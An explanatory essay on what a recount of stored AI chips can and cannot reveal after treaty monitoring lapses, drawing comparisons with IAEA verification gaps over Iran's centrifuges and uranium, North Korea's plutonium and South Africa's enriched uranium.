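# What a recount of stored AI chips cannot recover after monitoring lapses

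## What a recount of stored AI chips shows and what it leaves out

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. The most capable models need thousands of these chips working together, often for months, so several groups of researchers have proposed treaties that would restrain AI development by controlling the chips. Under such a treaty, some chips would keep running under supervision, while others would be switched off and stored in guarded halls, where inspectors would use cameras and seals to check that nobody was using them. No such treaty exists, and the rules for stored chips are so far only drafts. Claims about how those rules could fail are therefore mostly inferences from the drafts and from older kinds of arms inspection.

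Supervision of this kind can lapse if a government expels the inspectors, or if an agreement collapses and is restored a few months later. When inspectors return, they will naturally count the chips and compare the serial numbers with their list. Even if everything matches, the count can leave out much of what they wanted to know.

### Why a treaty would gather chips in a few places

AI systems depend on data, algorithms and computing hardware. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues centre their account of treaty inspection on chips because a physical asset is easier to control verifiably than data or code. They think nobody could yet verify rules about the computations inside a data centre, though five years of serious effort could change that. Verification is harder when chips are scattered. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI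 Development* (2025) favours concentrating them physically, and notes that lost or stolen chips would be difficult to find because they look much like other computers from a distance.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turn this into treaty language in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure a run's size). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and they call their numbers best guesses.

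The draft measures hardware in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, whether in one building or joined by fast network links, would have to be in a facility declared to the coalition's technical body. The threshold is a compromise, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many, and they would have to run continuously for about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

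Each government would have 120 days to find its larger clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers or other unique identifiers where these exist. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving chips, a government would give 14 days' notice and wait for the technical body's approval, and inspectors could watch the move. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body had arranged for its destruction to be certified.

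Declared chips could keep running as long as inspectors could tell what they were running. If the technical body judged that it could not be sure enough of this, Article VII of the draft would require the owner to switch the chips off, and inspectors or approved devices would continually verify that they stayed off. Stored chips would therefore, in many cases, be ones whose use inspectors had already been unable to verify, and storing them would provide only as much assurance as the monitoring did.

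Gathering the chips in a few known halls is also meant to guard against breakout, which Scher and colleagues describe as an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. The chips are easier to watch there, and easier to disable if their owner attempts a breakout. But as long as the chips exist, breakout time, which is how long a party would need to create superintelligence after deciding to break the agreement, may be short. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that scrapping existing chips and the industry that makes them might extend it to a decade or more, because a violator would first have to rebuild that industry. Their draft keeps the chips anyway because they can do useful work, and relies on monitoring to compensate for the shorter breakout time.

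### The unbroken record

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons, uses the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken record, from seals, cameras and inspections, that lets an inspector rely on earlier findings about an item. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) uses this idea to define monitoring tools. Containment, such as a wall or a closed cask, maintains continuity of knowledge "by preventing undetected access to, or movement of, the items". Surveillance does so by collecting information through an inspector's observation or recording devices. A seal joins the moving parts of a container so that nobody can get in without opening the seal or breaking the container. An inspector who wants to rely on a seal must also examine the container and the fastening.

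Seals mean that inspectors do not have to repeat measurements. If they measured a container in March and find its seal intact in September, the March figures are still valid. A broken seal does not prove that anything is missing, and the IAEA's final recourse is to verify the material itself. This works only if a new measurement can resolve the doubt created by the broken seal, and with chips it often cannot.

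A gap is the period in which nobody kept the record. Re-baselining means counting, identifying and examining an inventory again after a gap to give monitoring a new starting point. A recount is the part of re-baselining that establishes how many chips are present and whether they are the registered ones.

### An example store

Suppose a government has declared a store of 10,000 H100-equivalents. The chips ran for two years before the technical body concluded that it could no longer verify their use. The operator then cut the power and inspectors sealed the hall. Some time later, monitoring stops for 60 days. No inspectors visit, the cameras record nothing, and nobody can vouch for the seals. The inspectors then return, recount the whole store, and find every registered chip. This example assumes that their result is correct and that none of the chips they counted is counterfeit.

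If all the chips were H100s in the common eight-chip servers, the hall would hold 1,250 servers, and the chips would be worth a little over $300 million at the 2025 price. When running, they would draw about 10 megawatts, based on the conversion in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for AI agreements. According to the paper, that is close to the smallest size at which satellites reliably detect a data centre.

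A store of 10,000 H100s could reach the draft's forbidden threshold well within sixty days. Sixteen H100s need two years to reach it, so 10,000 working at the same efficiency would need a little over one day. A real cluster of that size would probably lose some efficiency, but sixty days is about 50 times that long.

The gap is also short enough to fit between two updates of the register, which may be 90 days apart. The entries before and after the gap could be identical and still accurate.

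### Why the count cannot choose between histories

The recount rules out the serious possibilities that the government sold these chips, destroyed them or permanently moved them to a secret site. An inspector therefore knows that this hardware is being monitored again.

An inspection examines the store only as it is that day, so the past can affect the result only through the present condition of what the inspectors examine. Suppose that in one history of the gap the chips stayed off for 60 days, and in another the government ran them for most of that time, carried off the results and switched everything off again. If both histories leave the store in the same condition, any given measurement result is equally likely under either, so inspectors cannot tell which one happened, even with better instruments.

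The same point in terms of probability uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising odds in the light of evidence. Let A and B be the two histories and R the result of an examination:

P(A | R) / P(B | R) = [P(R | A) / P(R | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The last fraction is the inspector's odds before the recount. The fraction in front of it is the ratio of the result's probabilities under the two histories. When both histories end in the same condition, this ratio equals 1 and the recount does not change the inspector's odds.

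Some invented numbers show what this does to a clean recount. Suppose the inspector arrives with the beliefs in the middle column.

| What happened in the gap | Before the recount | After every chip is found |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 94.7% |
| The government took chips and kept them | 5% | 0% |
| The government ran the chips in the hall | 5% | 5.3% |

Finding every chip rules out theft and divides its 5 per cent probability between the two remaining possibilities in proportion to their earlier probabilities. The probability of secret use therefore rises slightly, while the odds that the hall was idle rather than secretly in use stay at 18 to 1.

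All this assumes that the two histories end in the same condition, but they seldom match exactly, because use wears the machines and adds to electricity meter readings. Inspectors can recover an event in the gap only if it left a trace, which is a lasting physical or documentary effect that someone can examine later. A recount only reads serial numbers, which use does not change. A clean count may therefore miss a trace in the chips or in a power company's files that a fuller re-baselining could find. Or there may be no trace left, because the event made none or because the government removed it, in which case further examination would not help. Residual uncertainty is the doubt about the gap that remains after every available check.

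### What the government could have done in the gap

The simplest possibility is that the government switched the power on and trained a model. Training produces a file of weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Someone can carry that file out on storage drives and wipe the servers. Chips may wear with use, but these had already run for two years when the inspectors sealed the hall, and 60 more days at the same load would add only about 8 per cent to their total use. To infer from wear whether the chips ran during the gap, an inspector would have to distinguish 24 months of use from 26, and would need to know how worn the chips were when the gap began.

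This counts as diversion, which means moving a controlled item out of its declared place or use, even though no chip has left the hall. The IAEA glossary has a narrower word for comparable cases, misuse. It gives the example of an operator secretly irradiating undeclared uranium in an inspected reactor to make plutonium. The operator puts the uranium in and later takes it out, while the reactor stays in place.

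Copying information would take less time and far fewer chips. Servers in the store might still hold model weights from their working years. The hardware also contains firmware, its built-in software, and may contain secret keys that a chip uses to prove its identity to a monitoring system. Scher and colleagues envisage on-chip mechanisms for checking how chips are used and disabling them remotely, which would make such secrets worth stealing. How easily a technician could extract them depends on the design. Copying leaves the original files and keys in place, so a recount would find nothing missing. Resealing the hall would not recover copies already taken elsewhere, and if the government has obtained the keys, the restarted monitoring may be less trustworthy than before.

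The government could also have taken chips away and brought them back. It might prefer this if it expected satellites or power meters to reveal any activity in the known hall, or if it wanted to combine the registered chips with undeclared ones. Moving all 1,250 servers out and back within 60 days would be a large job, but 125 of them would provide 1,000 H100-equivalents, more than sixty times the largest cluster that the draft would leave unmonitored. The move would breach the rules on notice and approval, but the register would be correct again once the servers were back in their racks.

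A government could do all of these things during the same gap, and each affects breakout time. An estimate that counts from the inspectors' return assumes that the government is starting from nothing. If it has a trained model, or the keys to its own monitoring, it has already done some of the forbidden work.

### How uranium differs

Nuclear inspectors face a milder version of this problem, because uranium used in a weapons programme is usually missing or altered afterwards. The IAEA plans its inspections around the approximate amount of material that could be used to make a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium, that is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. If that material goes into a weapon, the store is short by the same amount. Even a series of small thefts can show up when inspectors compare what came in and went out with what is left.

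Using nuclear material also leaves physical evidence. Enrichment changes the proportions of uranium's isotopes. A reactor consumes part of its fuel, and the gamma radiation from what remains depends on the fuel's history. Handling the material releases particles, so inspectors wipe surfaces with clean cotton cloths and send them to laboratories that can analyse single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. According to the glossary, these samples can reveal both past and current activities.

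Like a recount of chips, a new measurement of uranium metal would not reveal that a government had taken it out of storage and returned it untouched, because its weight and composition would be the same. But the government would have gained little, since uranium has to be transformed or remain in a weapon to be useful to a weapons programme, whereas a chip can do prohibited work and then be returned to storage. The rules for ending controls reflect this difference. The IAEA can end its controls on nuclear material once a reactor has consumed it or dilution has made it useless. Work does not use up a chip in that way, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would keep even a chip that no longer works on the register until its certified destruction.

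### What the proposals say about a lapse

No published work appears to address lost continuity of knowledge over AI chips by name, though the literature is young and scattered and may well contain some. Several proposals address related questions, mostly about where chips are and who holds them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a registry that would follow each high-performance chip from its manufacture, and warns that the registry could become merely symbolic without routine and credible verification. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would use the paper trail to make the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip, and suggests that random audits would probably be enough to catch evidence of diversion. In the example store, the holder never changes and the audit finds every chip.

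*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could perhaps verify the locations and owners of many existing chips retroactively. That would help with chips that changed hands before a treaty began, but it would not show what a chip had computed while in its proper place.

The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the technical body a general power to revise its methods, and it allows for remote deactivation of chips when inspectors cannot verify compliance. Its articles on consolidation and chip use contain no procedure for restarting the record after a gap. Koopmanschap and Barten find that, of the eight proposals they examine, only this one gathers chips into monitored facilities, and they judge the arrangement technically sufficient. If monitoring and powering off chips still left uncertainty, they would shut down the whole facility, which they consider reliable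 because the operator can cut the power to every chip from a single point. If the operator cooperates, a shutdown is a reasonable answer to doubts about what the chips will do next, but it does not resolve doubts about what they have already done. A government that trained its model during the gap would lose little from a shutdown because it would already have the model.

Harack and colleagues list the uneven burden of proof for negative claims among the difficulties of verifying AI agreements. The statement that nobody used these chips for 60 days is such a claim, and it covers an unmonitored period. The closest practical experience still comes from nuclear monitoring and concerns machines more than material. In Iran, the IAEA lost its continuous record of centrifuges, which enrich uranium and, like chips, remain after use.

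## Iran's centrifuges and uranium after inspectors lost access

The IAEA has lost continuity of knowledge in Iran twice. In February 2021 Iran stopped letting it monitor the workshops that make centrifuges, and in June 2025 Israeli and American air strikes halted its inspections of Iran's enriched uranium. The agency regards only the centrifuge loss as permanent. In September 2025 it said that it "will not be able to restore" continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, and that the loss over uranium "urgently needs to be addressed" (quoted in Institute for Science and International Security, 2025).

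A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the slightly lighter molecules containing uranium-235 gather near the middle. Each machine separates very little, so engineers connect them in cascades, which in Iran hold up to about 170 of the newer models. The spinning tube is called the rotor, and in some designs thin flexible joints called bellows connect its sections. Iran had enriched uranium to 60 per cent, while nuclear power plants often use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent and weapons need roughly 90 per cent.

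### How the record of centrifuge production ended

Iran has had a basic inspection agreement with the IAEA since 1974, under the treaty that bans the spread of nuclear weapons. The agreement applies to nuclear material, so it covers enrichment plants but not the workshops that make centrifuges, which hold no such material. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers covered the workshops as well. It capped enrichment to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, and it allowed the agency to monitor the production of centrifuge parts and check that stored centrifuges stayed in storage.

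The United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran argued that this entitled it to drop its own commitments, which it did in stages from May 2019 until it stopped applying the deal altogether on 23 February 2021. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), inspectors could no longer count new centrifuge rotors and bellows after that date, find out which machines these went into, or confirm that stored centrifuges were still in storage. They also lost track of Iran's production of heavy water, which some reactors that can produce plutonium need, and of uranium ore concentrate, the raw material for enrichment.

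Iran at first continued to operate the agency's cameras and other monitoring equipment, but kept the data they collected (Institute for Science and International Security, 2022). This arrangement ended in June 2022, after the agency's board censured Iran for not meeting its basic inspection obligations. At Iran's request, inspectors removed 27 cameras and two other monitoring devices between 9 and 11 June. They stored the equipment under agency seals at the same sites, according to an IAEA report of September 2022. Reuters' *Any Trump deal with Iran must tackle nuclear watchdog's blind spots* (2025) reports that by then the agency had gone more than a year without access to footage from the centrifuge workshops.

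The agency has never been able to use the recordings made from 21 February 2021 to 8 June 2022, and no recordings exist for the years since. The existing recordings could still shorten the gap if Iran released them. The IAEA wrote in November 2022 that it would first have to confirm their integrity, completeness and accuracy, because Iran had been in charge of the equipment for more than 15 months. Even perfect footage would show only the rooms where the agency had installed cameras. Some of the footage may no longer exist, because inspectors left the recordings from two component workshops in Isfahan, where Israel and the United States later bombed nuclear sites.

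Over the next three years the agency became steadily less hopeful. When the cameras came down, its director general, Rafael Grossi, warned in a June 2022 IAEA report that the agency could no longer hope for full confidence even if Iran returned to the deal. In September 2022 he told the IAEA's board that Iran would have to hand over comprehensive records, and that "even then, considerable challenges would remain" in confirming the centrifuge inventory. In November 2022 the agency expected a new baseline to take considerable time and to be somewhat uncertain, with the uncertainty growing the longer the lapse went on. By May 2025 it had concluded that it could not restore continuity of knowledge at all for centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate.

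The IAEA has given slightly different reasons for this loss. In May 2025 it pointed to more than four years without monitoring, and in its September 2025 report it pointed to the removal of the equipment in 2022. Inspectors could still count centrifuges and start a new record, but they could not connect it to what they knew in February 2021.

### Machines of unknown origin

Throughout these years the agency kept counting centrifuges in the enrichment plants, where the older agreement still applied. Schiff (2026), in *Reconstructing Iran's Nuclear Baseline*, writes that Iran also denied access to the plants at Natanz and Fordow after February 2021. The agency's report contradicts this, since it records inspections at both sites on 27 and 28 May 2025, about two weeks before the war. Iran had ended the daily access the deal provided, but regular visits continued.

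Inspectors could see about 20,000 installed centrifuges. In May 2025 they found five more cascades of advanced IR-4 centrifuges at the main Natanz plant than they had reported a quarter earlier, which probably meant more than 800 extra machines. They did not know which workshop had made these machines or how many others it had made in the same months.

In 2024, inspectors watched trucks deliver hundreds more IR-6 centrifuges, one of Iran's most capable models, to Fordow, a plant inside a mountain south of Tehran. Iran had notified the agency, as it should, that it would install them. An official familiar with the inspectors' work told Reuters that the inspectors had no idea where the machines had come from. The delivery showed that Iran could make and store these centrifuges by the hundred without the agency knowing where, though nothing about it suggests that Iran had hidden these ones.

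Iran Watch, a research project that follows Iran's weapons programmes, has estimated the possible surplus by assuming that Iran's workshops made 10 per cent more advanced centrifuges than its declared plants received from February 2021 to May 2025. In that case, Schiff reports, Iran would have over 1,300 advanced centrifuges that nobody has accounted for. The calculation implies that about 13,000 were installed over the period. Inspectors could check that number, but inspecting the declared plants cannot show whether the assumed 10 per cent is right. At 2 per cent the surplus would be about 260 machines, and at 25 per cent about 3,250.

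A surplus of 1,300 centrifuges would be enough for a small covert plant, according to Schiff. By comparison, a pair of linked cascades at Fordow with at most 350 IR-6 machines was turning 20 per cent uranium into 60 per cent uranium in May 2025, when the plant was producing more than 34 kg of the 60 per cent material a month. Schiff argues that the air strikes made any surplus machines more important, because the strikes probably destroyed the centrifuges running at Natanz and Fordow. According to Rauf's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025), satellite images also show damage to Iran's centrifuge manufacturing plant. That damage may have slowed production since, but it does not help establish how many machines had left the workshops before the strikes.

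### The uranium stock after June 2025

Until the war, the IAEA could track Iran's uranium fairly closely. It verified enriched product when operators detached the cylinders from the cascades, and accepted Iran's estimates for the small share still inside the centrifuges. The table shows the agency's last two figures for uranium held as hexafluoride, in kilograms of uranium. The later column comes from its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

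| Enriched up to | 17 May 2025 | 13 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,221.4 | 2,391.1 |
| 5% | 5,508.8 | 6,024.4 |
| 20% | 274.5 | 184.1 |
| 60% | 408.6 | 440.9 |

In those four weeks the 20 per cent stock shrank by 90 kg and the 60 per cent stock grew by 32 kg, roughly as expected from the production rate at Fordow. The June column is an estimate based on earlier inspections, past operating records and information that Iran supplied up to 12 June, but inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kg in the 60 per cent stock. The other 8 kg contain at most about 5 kg of uranium-235, a fifth of the 25 kg that the agency uses as its rough amount for one weapon. The whole 60 per cent stock contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg.

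When Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the agency stopped its inspections. The United States bombed three sites on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw all inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo in September on steps for resuming inspections, but Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November. In January 2026 the agency warned Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material out of weapons work.

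A week later the IAEA reported that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complop at Isfahan where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran replied that its position had not changed, and on 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again. By June 2026 the agency could not provide any information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of the stock. In a resolution that month, the IAEA's board (2026) noted that the agency, in its annual safeguards report for 2025, could not reach a conclusion about material that Iran had previously declared.

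The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June 2026 that gave negotiators 60 days to reach a nuclear deal, but inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites by the autumn. The agency's report of 1 September still dated its figure of 440.9 kg to 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power station from 12 to 15 September, the only site in Iran they had inspected since June. In November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the American president was threatening further attacks. It also affirmed a "firm commitment" to resume its obligations once conditions allowed, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany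 accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a meeting of the agency's board, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was in the Isfahan tunnels, but no inspector has been inside since the attacks to confirm it. Iran may have moved some of the uranium before the attacks. Schiff mentions satellite images from June 2025 of convoys carrying blue barrels out of Isfahan. Some analysts take these as evidence of a transfer, but Schiff cautions that images cannot show what the barrels held.

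In its latest report, of 13 November, the agency singles out an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned their first visit for the following day, when the war began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The plant could hold centrifuges that inspectors never counted, perhaps close to uranium they have not measured since the attacks. No public evidence shows this, but the agency cannot rule it out without access.

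### What a new baseline would take

Diplomats have long expected any new deal with Iran to begin with re-baselining. Schiff would start with an Iranian declaration covering centrifuge production, assembly and movement since February 2021, surviving centrifuges, and any previously undeclared enrichment plants. Inspectors would then assess the bomb damage and count and tag each rotor, each bellows and each machine used to make them. They would visit the workshops at Karaj, Isfahan and Natanz, read purchase records for parts and raw materials, and interview the people who did the work.

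Tagging makes future monitoring possible by letting inspectors recognise a rotor when they next see it, but it cannot reveal a rotor that Iran has not shown them. Inspectors can use purchase records and interviews to test whether the declaration is complete. In a hypothetical case, if Iran bought enough carbon fibre for 15,000 rotors but declared 13,000, inspectors could ask about the discrepancy. Scrap and failed parts might explain it, and an operator who kept two sets of books could hide it. Schiff still thinks an imperfect declaration is worth having. It gives inspectors a list that later findings can contradict, which makes concealment riskier for Iran.

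Iran would have to state the location, quantity and chemical form of its uranium at each enrichment level. Inspectors would need access to storage sites and transport records, and the bombed sites would need excavation first. Retrieving gas cylinders from collapsed tunnels would be slow and chemically hazardous.

In June 2025, before the bombing, Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a think-tank, told Reuters that establishing a baseline might take months. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, said that it would depend partly on Iran's cooperation, and that a significant risk of an incomplete picture would remain even then. Schiff, writing a year later, gives reasons why even a fully cooperative government might be unable to reconstruct its past. Air strikes probably destroyed some records, and Iran's enemies have killed leading scientists. Iran also probably split its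 programme into compartments to prevent leaks, so only a few people knew certain parts of it.

A government that is hiding centrifuges will hand over incomplete records, but so will an honest government whose archive was bombed. Gaps in Iran's records would therefore be weaker evidence of concealment than they would have been before the war. Schiff notes that the agency may also have difficulty checking a claim by Iran that some of its uranium lies crushed under a mountain.

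### Stocks with a last figure and production without one

Inspectors test a stock with a simple balance:

missing amount = last verified stock + recorded additions − recorded removals − amount found now

The calculation for the 60 per cent uranium starts from 440.9 kg. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew of, so Iran has probably added little since then, though nobody has confirmed this. If inspectors found 400 kg, they would know that 40.9 kg was missing, even if they never learned whether Iran had diverted it or a bomb had scattered it. The missing amount would contain about 25 kg of uranium-235, which is one weapon's worth by the agency's measure. The 17 months since the last inspection do not make the starting figure less certain.

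The same balance fails for centrifuges because inspectors don't know how many Iran has added. Suppose Iran declares 1,000 centrifuges in a warehouse, and inspectors count 1,000 there. The count confirms the declaration for that warehouse, but it would have been the same if Iran had made another 1,300 and kept them elsewhere. As with the clean recount of chips, the result doesn't change the inspectors' estimate of the odds that Iran has hidden centrifuges.

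Whether the agency can recover a count depends on whether inspectors had a figure when the record broke and whether anyone could add to the total unseen afterwards, not on whether the item is material or machinery. The agency has a May 2025 count of the 20,000 installed centrifuges, which it could in principle check against the wreckage. Heavy water and ore concentrate are on its list of things it cannot restore, because nobody recorded how much Iran made. The uranium total is also less certain than the 440.9 kg figure suggests. Ore concentrate has been unmonitored since 2021, so even if the known stock matched perfectly, Iran could have uranium that never entered the agency's accounts.

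### Which loss a chip store resembles

The example store resembles either the uranium or the centrifuges, depending on what the inspectors want to know. If they want to know whether the chips are all still there, it resembles the uranium but is easier to check. The register gives an exact last count, nobody has bombed the hall, and chips cannot get stuck inside a machine where inspectors would have to estimate their number. A full recount settles whether any chips are missing, while the agency can only hope for such a clear result at Isfahan.

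A recount cannot show whether the stored chips were used while nobody was watching, just as the agency could not learn what Iran's centrifuge workshops made after February 2021 by counting the machines installed at Natanz. In both cases, anything produced could have been removed before inspectors returned. The 60-day gap in the example is worse than a loss of access to recordings, because the cameras recorded nothing. If they had kept running and the government had held on to the recordings, inspectors would have some prospect of recovering the record later, as the agency did in early 2022. Iran's case suggests that a chip treaty should require monitoring data to be copied out of the country as it is made, while the host government is still cooperating.

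The comparison with centrifuges fails in two ways, one of which favours the inspectors. A chip store has a known capacity, whereas nobody outside Iran knows how many workshops were making rotors or how fast, so there is no firm upper limit on the number of surplus centrifuges. The example store needs a little over a day to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, so in 60 days it could perform at most about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Each further day of lapse raises that maximum by a little under 10^24 FLOP. The true figure is somewhere between zero and the maximum. That range is wide, but inspectors can calculate it without the government's help. It covers only the registered chips, and a government that had linked them to undeclared ones could have done more.

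The other difference favours the violator. A hidden centrifuge takes up space and is useless without uranium and hundreds of similar machines, so inspectors with wide enough access and enough time might find the plant. A secret training run produces a file, and finding one copy would not show that there were no others. The most thorough search that Schiff proposes for Iran, with named sites and interviews, would therefore be less effective against two months of secret computing than against 1,300 missing centrifuges.

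The nearest equivalent of the centrifuge workshops would be a chip factory. If monitoring lapsed there, new chips could leave without being registered, and a later recount of every store in the country could match the register while an unknown number of chips ran somewhere else. The example store avoids this problem only because all its chips were registered before the gap began.

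## Reconstructing the past in North Korea and South Africa

In the early 1990s the IAEA had to work out how much nuclear material North Korea and South Africa had made in plants that ran without inspection before the two countries signed agreements with the agency. Each country gave the agency a list of its nuclear material. Inspectors had to check that everything on the list existed, which the agency calls correctness, and that the list left nothing out, which it calls completeness. A recount of chips can settle correctness, but completeness depends on what happened earlier. Inspectors recovered far more of the nuclear history in South Africa than in North Korea.

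### North Korea's plutonium and its waste

Plutonium forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs. To use it in a weapon, a government must dissolve the spent fuel and separate the plutonium chemically. This process, called reprocessing, leaves radioactive waste. In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had reprocessed a few damaged fuel rods from its 5-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon, in a single campaign in the spring of 1990. According to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994), the campaign yielded about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for a bomb.

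Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste. They also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where operators handled freshly purified plutonium. These wipes gave the age of the material. Plutonium-241 slowly decays into another element, americium-241. Purification removes the americium, which then builds up again from zero. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14.3 years, so t years after purification the ratio is roughly:

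americium-241 / plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

This gives about 5 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. Albright reports that the samples pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The isotopes in the declared plutonium also did not match those in the declared waste. The longer fuel stays in a running reactor, the larger the share of its plutonium that is plutonium-240, so plutonium and waste from the same fuel should contain the isotopes in the same proportions. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, compared the plutonium and waste to "two gloves which don't match" in a briefing to the UN Security Council (IAEA, 1993). The mismatch meant there had to be both plutonium and waste that North Korea had not declared.

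The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing from the declaration, because the proportions are the same in a gram as in a kilogram. Inspectors considered two explanations. North Korea might have reprocessed more fuel from an older research reactor, which would add a few tens of grams at most, or it might have taken more fuel from the 5-megawatt reactor, which could add several kilograms. North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste. Some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the glove-box measurements.

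The volume of waste would have helped to establish how much plutonium North Korea had separated. Blix told the Security Council that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, while separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. Satellite images showed two places at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores. North Korea had covered one with earth and planted trees on it, and hidden the lower storey of the other behind landscaping. The agency asked for samples from both, and for historical operating records. North Korea said the sites were military and refused. In April 1993 the agency's board found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

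### The reactor core

The fuel still inside the reactor offered another way to tell whether North Korea had grams or kilograms of plutonium. North Korea said that, apart from the damaged rods, this was the first core, loaded when the reactor started in 1986. But the reactor had shut down in 1989, for about 70 days according to one American official. Albright estimates that this was long enough to remove at least half the fuel and possibly all of it, which would have contained 7 to 14 kg of plutonium.

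Measuring the total plutonium in the core would not have shown whether it was the reactor's first core or its second. Albright's best estimate for the core in 1994 was 25 kg, which implies about 1,200 days at full power. A first core would have reached that figure if the reactor had run about 40 per cent of the time since 1986, and a second core if it had run about two-thirds of the time since 1989. Reactors of this type have averaged about 60 per cent worldwide, so either history was possible. North Korea had not supplied the operating records that might have ruled one out.

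Each rod's position also mattered, because fuel near the centre of the core absorbs several times as much radiation as fuel at the edge. A lightly irradiated rod would be normal at the edge, but one found at the centre might be a replacement. The core held about 7,700 rods in 812 channels. The agency wanted to choose a few hundred rods from known positions as they came out, keep them apart under seal and measure them later. It had explained this to North Korea in February 1993, more than a year before the unloading.

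On 12 May 1994 North Korea told the IAEA that it had already begun unloading the fuel. It let inspectors watch but not select rods. It had earlier said the work would take two months, but by using a new machine and working around the clock, it removed almost half the fuel by 27 May. The IAEA offered three ways to save the measurements. North Korea proposed instead that inspectors sample the rods later, from the storage pond. It argued in a statement circulated by the IAEA that measuring all the fuel at that stage would give "the most correct results".

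Measuring every rod would have shown how much plutonium the discharged fuel contained, but not where each rod had been in the core. The agency rejected the proposal because those measurements could not show whether this was the first core or whether anyone had removed fuel in earlier years. On 2 June it declared that the opportunity had gone. North Korea's ambassador, Pak (1994), called this a "hasty conclusion" in a letter to the Security Council.

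The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) said the unloading had seriously damaged the agency's ability to find out whether North Korea had declared all its plutonium, and described the result as "irreversible". Inspectors were reasonably confident that none of the discharged fuel had since gone missing, because they had it under seals and cameras, but they could not reconstruct where the rods had been before the unloading. Eight years later, the IAEA (2002) still could not verify North Korea's 1992 declaration.

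Inspectors had more success with a shorter gap at the reprocessing plant. Between February 1993 and March 1994, the cameras there stopped for certain periods, and inspectors found broken seals. Reprocessing contaminates equipment, so they took samples and measured gamma radiation at selected points to check whether the plant had run. The first results showed no sign that it had reprocessed recently irradiated fuel. This is the closest precedent in either country for the example store, since inspectors were trying to find out whether known equipment had run while nobody was watching.

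### South Africa's missing uranium-235

South Africa's list, submitted in October 1991, included several hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235). A pilot plant near Pretoria had made it between 1978 and 1989. The government had built six nuclear weapons with some of the uranium, then dismantled them and melted the metal down before inspectors came. It did not admit this until March 1993.

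Inspectors began with a balance. An enrichment plant moves uranium-235 from one stream of uranium to another without creating or destroying any, so:

uranium-235 in highly enriched product = amount in feed − amount in low-enriched product − amount in leftovers

The operators had measured the enriched uranium carefully, but not the depleted uranium left over, which they considered almost worthless. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, puts the depleted uranium at 370,643 kg, with an average uranium-235 content of 0.456 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.071 percentage points. Multiplying the weight by the standard deviation gives 263 kg of uranium-235. Two standard deviations come to 526 kg, which is the uncertainty South Africa published and about 21 times the agency's 25 kg measure for one weapon.

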